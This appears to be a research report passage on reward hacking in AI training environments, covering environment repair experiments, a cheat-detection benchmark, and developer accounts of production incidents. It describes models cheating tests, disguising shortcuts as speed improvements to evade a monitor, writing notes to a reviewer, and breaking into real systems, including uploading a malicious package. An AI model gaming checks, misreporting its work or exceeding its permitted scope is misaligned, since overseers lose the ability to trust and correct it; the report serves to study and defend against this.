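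Exploits spread only on problems that the model usually failed. On those problems, a cheating attempt was often the only one of eight to earn reward. The hardest environments may therefore need the most careful verifiers.

Exposure predicts which exploit spreads first, but not which ones spread later. In four of the six runs with two kinds of bad answer, the more frequent kind spread first, although the judge accepted the other kind more often. In three of those four runs, the other kind had replaced it by step 300. Once most attempts use an exploit that the judge usually accepts, only an exploit accepted even more often earns an above-average reward. A developer that repaired the top-ranked flaw before training might therefore see the next one exploited later in the same run.

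This evidence comes from seeded flaws in a small model. Before the seeding, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns, and unseeded models did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. The rule also does not help when the starting model never produces an exploit, because $p$ is then zero in any sample of its attempts.

### Repair while the solver trains

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) continued repairing environments during training, while the solver was searching for exploits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter solver for 160 steps on 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of built-in weakness, such as tests that the solver could edit and files that revealed the answers. Whenever a passing attempt triggered a warning, a 32-billion-parameter model tried to repair that environment for later steps.

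A repair also had to pass three gates. It had to leave the instructions and scored tests intact, reject the cheats that triggered it, and accept known good solutions. When the warning is a false alarm, the supposed cheat is really a correct solution, and a repair that rejects it should also reject equivalent good solutions. No repair can then pass both of the last two gates. The audited runs had 448 false alarms, and the gates blocked every resulting repair.

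The argument assumes that all correct solutions get the same test results, which is doubtful when those results also depend on format or speed. An unusual but correct solution could then fail a repaired test that the stored solutions pass.

The attempt that triggered the repair keeps its reward. Training then briefly strengthens the cheat, but a penalty would teach the solver to avoid the detector instead of the cheat. This happened in one comparison run, where a model read the solver's reasoning and code and removed the reward for anything that looked like cheating. The solver began to describe its shortcuts as routine speed improvements, and by the end of training the monitor caught less than 1 percent of them.

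The table compares the main approaches. The first column of figures gives the share of attempts that involved cheating, averaged over the whole run. The other two columns cover 120 new, unrepaired tasks. The last is held-out Pass@8, the share of those tasks the solver genuinely solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Approach | Cheating in training | Cheating on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
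|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Removal of suspicious tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on running the code | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Repair before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
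| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Removing suspicious tasks failed because the detector sometimes flagged honest work. With 16 attempts at each task, occasional false alarms left only 5 of the 256 tasks by the end. A filter that seems cautious can thus severely skew the task distribution, because only tasks that are never flagged remain.

Repair before training did badly by itself because the untrained solver found few of the weaknesses, so only 9 tasks were repaired. Copying each repair to tasks with the same structure brought the total to 192, and cheating then almost disappeared. The comparison is therefore less one-sided than 36.9 versus 0.06 percent suggests. Either repairing during training or copying the repairs was enough for most of the improvement, and the uncertainty ranges for the last three rows of the table overlap.

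Copying repairs works because a builder tends to reuse its designs. When one mistake creates the same weakness in hundreds of environments, one good repair can remove it from all of them. In the full version, 11 direct repairs and 341 copied ones covered all 256 tasks and took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

### Flaws that appear only as the solver improves

Without countermeasures, the solver in this experiment cheated very little for the first 50 steps. Its cheating rate then rose sharply from about step 72 and averaged 66 percent over the last ten steps. An inspection in the first third of the run would have found almost nothing wrong. Repair before training missed all 64 tasks with two of the eight kinds of weakness, because the starting model did not exploit those weaknesses.

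Solvers can exploit some flaws only once they know enough to devise the cheat. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues secured 32 environments against tampering but left each with only two or three test cases. One task asked for the largest common divisor that certain pairs of numbers can have. The two visible examples used the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The solver learned to return 1 for every number of the same form, which is wrong for 15. It had not touched the tests or read any forbidden file, so the tampering detectors did not flag it.

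The researchers caught such cheats by giving several passing programs new inputs and comparing their answers. If two programs pass the same tests but give different answers for an input such as 15, at least one of them is wrong. This led to 88 additions to the tests and reduced cheating from 22.3 to 2.1 percent. The method needs no answer key, but it can miss an error that all the passing programs share. To catch some of these errors, the researchers also checked unanimous answers against the instructions.

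Late repair was much less effective than early repair. In one run, repair began only after 80 training steps, by which time the solver had learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88 percent to zero within two steps, but the solver still cheated in 85.7 percent of attempts on new tasks with the old weaknesses. If that solver became the next builder, its training environments would look clean, but it would still tend to cheat. Environments therefore have to be repaired before the solver learns to cheat.

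Delaying the repairs by 20 or 50 steps had little effect on the cheating rate, because they still arrived before the surge at step 72. But the 50-step delay reduced Pass@8 to 39.2 percent.

The conditions of this experiment favoured repair. The repairing model was eight times the size of the solver, whereas a model that builds environments for its successor may be the weaker of the two. The researchers also built in most of the weaknesses themselves, designed the detectors with such weaknesses in mind, and had included 3,000 examples of cheating in the solver's earlier training. The detectors flagged all 731 cheating attempts on two kinds of weakness that did not appear in training, which is encouraging. But both kinds leaked answers into the solver's workspace or settings, and the detectors looked for that kind of access.

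### How reliably models recognise cheating

Many repair systems rely on a model to recognise a cheat from the record of an attempt. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a test of this skill. It contains 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 kinds of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and software engineers checked them.

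The best model in January 2026, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. The score penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms, so it is not the percentage of cheats caught. Coin flips would score about 50 percent on a set with this mix. Newer models are probably better, but comparing sessions will probably still help, because it is easier to notice that one attempt skipped the work when others did it.

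Models also did better when a larger share of the sessions in a group were honest. An exploit that has spread to most attempts is therefore harder to notice by comparing them, which is another reason to look for it early. Models had the most trouble with cheats that can be recognized only by understanding the task's purpose, such as a solution that passes but does not do what the user wanted. Human reviewers handled these well.

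Detectors that run the code avoid some of these problems. In the online repair experiments, a model that read only the solver's code wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of valid solutions, penalising about 86 of them for each real cheat it caught. Detectors that ran the code were more accurate overall, although slow but correct programs sometimes triggered them. Running code also cannot show whether a report is useful or an explanation is honest, so curricula with many such tasks still depend on judgement.

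The weak-to-strong results also depend on such a judgement, because GPT-5.6-Sol decided which successful attacks counted as cheating. The earlier audit used an unnamed model as judge, and a manual check of 49 of its environments found no false positives. The check covered only environments with confirmed cheats, so it could not show how many cheats the judge missed. Missed cheats would make the hardened environments look safer than they are.

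### Repair over more than one step

Most of these experiments improve a set of environments once, for one solver. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) comes closer to a lineage of environments, although it builds them to test agents rather than train them. Starting from one simulated online shop with 51 tools, its pipeline made changes step by step to produce 200 shops with 384 different tools in total. The pipeline removes environments with faulty tools before the next step so that their errors do not accumulate.

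The code in the shops passed 90.8 percent of its tests, and a judging model found no significant decline in how faithfully the steps carried out the intended changes. This supports filtering as a way to stop simple faults from building up. But the builder never trained on its own environments, so habits could not pass from solver to builder.

*WorkRover* (2026) describes a repair process that can continue indefinitely. The process first checks whether a failure came from the environment or from the agent's mistake. If the environment was at fault, it proposes separate repairs to the working files, the task, the surrounding software and the verifier, and tests them alone and together, because some work only in combination. It adopts the smallest set that works, confirms it with new attempts, and keeps the previous version if the repair fails.

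Keeping the old version guards against bad repairs, but it also keeps the old flaw. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies this problem in agents that rewrite their own programs. Each line of programs starts from a correct one, and the researchers track whether later versions take unauthorized actions. They identify two reasons why a failure persists after the system has a chance to recover. One is historical eligibility, in which a program's past record keeps it available for selection. The other is keeping the current program after rejecting a proposed replacement. The archive can contain a correct version that the system never runs or uses as the starting point for the next edit.

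The same could happen to environments. An environment that passed last year's checks may re-enter the next curriculum even though this year's checks would reject it, and a failed repair may leave a known exploit in use. DeepSeek's practice of re-auditing tasks for each new training run addresses the first problem. For the second, a developer can drop environments it cannot repair, as WorkFactory did with its last 24 tasks. This removes the exploits but skews the task mix further if the hardest kinds of task are also the hardest to repair.

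## What developers have reported from production training

When a company trains its own models, staff have to act on warnings while new environments keep arriving and a model is already learning from the old ones. The most detailed public account of this process comes from Anthropic, which published it on 31 August 2026 after its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems.

### Early monitoring and the February rollback

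Anthropic began building its monitoring tools at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model that tended to cheat for reward. The company noticed this only late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that flag suspicious behaviour) into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that did not. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from relearning them.

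The notes are an example of a habit that spreads beyond the environment where the model learned it. In the original environment, the prompt mentioned a reviewer, so notes addressed to one would have seemed reasonable to an inspector. They looked strange only in other environments.

Repairing the environments late in training leaves the model with the habit it learned from their defects. Rolling back to earlier weights as well removes that habit, as long as the developer notices the problem before too much training would be lost. Some commentators point out that bad behaviour has so far appeared gradually during training, which gives developers time to notice it. They worry that a more capable model could learn to cheat too suddenly for developers to catch it in time.

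### The backlog and the April freeze

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and exploits and misconfigurations appeared faster than staff could remove or fix them.

A backlog lowers the catch rate, because a warning prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. If flawed environments stay in training until a person confirms the warning, the catch rate is

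$$c = w\,h\,u,$$

where $w$ is the share of defects that draw a warning, $h$ is the share of warnings that a person handles in time, and $u$ is the share of correct warnings that the person upholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitors flag 80 percent of defects and that reviewers are always right but can judge only 120 warnings a month. With 100 warnings a month, $c$ is 80 percent. If the company doubles its output of environments and the warnings double to 200, reviewers reach 60 percent of them and $c$ falls to 48 percent. If each defect would cause two others without any checks, the carry-over factor rises from 0.4 to 1.04. Defects would then start to accumulate, although neither the builder nor the monitors had got worse.

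Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments and, while investigating, found other faults in code that had grown messy over time. Such faults can affect every environment that runs on the shared code and can persist from one model to the next.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and overhauled the software and the review process. Rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for exploits, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and put them back only after fixing them. Every repaired environment had to pass certification again before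 it could enter another training run, which limits how many defects carry over when environments are reused.

### Reading the 10 percent figure

The 10 percent is the share of environments that were flagged, which can differ greatly from the share with defects. If Anthropic correctly flagged 100 of 1,000 environments and its inspection found 80 percent of all flawed ones, then 125 were flawed and 25 stayed in the mix after the freeze. If it found only half, then 200 were flawed and 100 stayed in. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection misses some flawed environments but does not estimate how many.

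Anthropic reported only one figure, which also cannot show a trend. The recurrence for defects has two unknowns, the rate of new defects $b$ and the carry-over factor $m$, and estimating both would require the defective share in at least three successive curricula, all inspected in the same way. The figure came from the most thorough inspection Anthropic had done, so an earlier figure from its weaker tools would not be comparable.

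It is also unclear how many of the flagged environments were written by models, because developers buy many environments from outside companies. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes vendors that clone a program such as PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write the scoring rubric. Other vendors buy a company's code, including old bugs and their fixes, and turn it into coding tasks. A defect in such an environment may be a human mistake that involved no earlier model. According to ChinaTalk, at least nine American vendors also sell data to Chinese laboratories. If a vendor sells the same environment to several developers, an exploit in it enters several lines of models at once, like the defects that pass between linked developers in the earlier calculation.

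### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make when defects are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitors flag 80 percent of the flawed ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers would then see 40 correct warnings and about 48 false ones. Reviewers who learn that most warnings are false will probably start to dismiss them too quickly. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning and wants environment owners to help make the monitors more precise.

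After the summer's incidents, the company also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the sandbox, and modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

The concern about evasion is well founded, since a penalty based on reasoning and code taught the solver in the online repair experiment to disguise its cheating. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called GRAFT, which lets the model learn from flagged attempts but confines that learning to a separate set of weights that the developer deletes after training. In experiments limited to small models and simple monitors, GRAFT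 also prevented cheats that the monitor could not detect. If the method works at a larger scale, it could leave the next builder without a habit of cheating even when some flawed environments remain in the curriculum.

Some commentators think developers don't need to remove every exploit, just as ordinary policing works if offenders usually get caught and can't tell when they will get away with it. But a solver makes many attempts at each environment and learns from the rewards where cheating works.

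### The September assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer study of four incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from.

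Anthropic's first search for these incidents was incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as severe.

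In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought that they had instead read the evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

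Researchers searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this bias and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. The bias has generally declined across Anthropic's production models and was lowest in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

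This is the closest any developer's report comes to showing a trend across generations, and it is encouraging. But it concerns a trait of the models, which can improve without any change in the number of flawed environments. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The proportions of a curriculum can therefore improve or worsen a model's habits even if no single environment is defective, so a skewed task distribution could matter as much as the exploits that inspectors look for.

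Tracing a trait like this to its cause is difficult in general. In December 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's two posts contain no such measurement, so its view that alignment environments explain part of the improvement remains a hypothesis.

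The audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A missing kind of test, like a missing kind of task in a curriculum, produces no failures to investigate. Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably did, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims about a simulation misled it. Reviewers of training environments often rely on similar transcripts, so a plausible explanation from the solver could hide an exploit from them in the same way.

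### What OpenAI has reported

Like Anthropic, OpenAI mistakenly let some of its automated graders see the model's chain of thought while scoring attempts in reinforcement learning. This affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

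The mistake is the clearest published case of a training defect that lasted through several releases of one company's models and then stopped. It is an example of inheritance through reuse, because it was in the system that ran the training and did not need a model to pass it on.

OpenAI has also repeatedly found problems that its tests had missed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the training and then restored limited access. It saw the episode as support for gradual deployment. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, replied that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. The earlier calculation with visible and hidden defects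 supports part of this criticism. But each new evaluation makes one kind of hidden failure visible for all later models, which permanently raises the catch rate.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. It had previously concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI was also working to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders.

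OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, in none. OpenAI credits several lines of work, including changes in pretraining and more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, but does not separate their effects. OpenAI designed the tests itself in response to the incident. Despite the improvement, it later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

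### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case, used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the same rigour is difficult to achieve with AI models because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

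The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants both AI agents and people to clean the training data, and graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, which would prevent a repeat of the earlier mistake. Developers should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, to preserve evidence of exploits. Penalising exploits may lead the model to hide them, though, if the penalty depends on a monitor it can fool.

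By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The first review comes closest to a check between generations, since a model would normally start writing environments for its successor while still in internal use. However, the review assesses the model and its safeguards, and a model that passes could still write weak verifiers.

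### Other developers

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, do not appear to have published comparable accounts of defects in their training environments. DeepSeek has described its inspection process but not how many flaws it finds in each new curriculum. Outside tests of finished models give some indirect evidence. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for safety problems, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

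OpenAI and Anthropic may have cleaner environments, or they may have trained their models not to cheat despite flawed ones. Gray Swan's test cannot distinguish the two. The test would be more useful for learning whether defects pass from one generation to the next if Gray Swan ran the same scenarios on several generations of one developer's models, because the inspection would then stay the same and come from outside the training loop.

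### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that chose what to measure and what to publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

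Access then improved on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, so readers can learn what an outside team concluded but cannot check most of the reasons. A company might well withhold the defect rate for each curriculum too, since it would reveal how the company builds its environments.

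METR studied the speed of research, which affects how much time there is for repairs, but not the quality of environments. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with people still in control of the research. Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. At that pace, another month-long freeze would take up most of the time between models.
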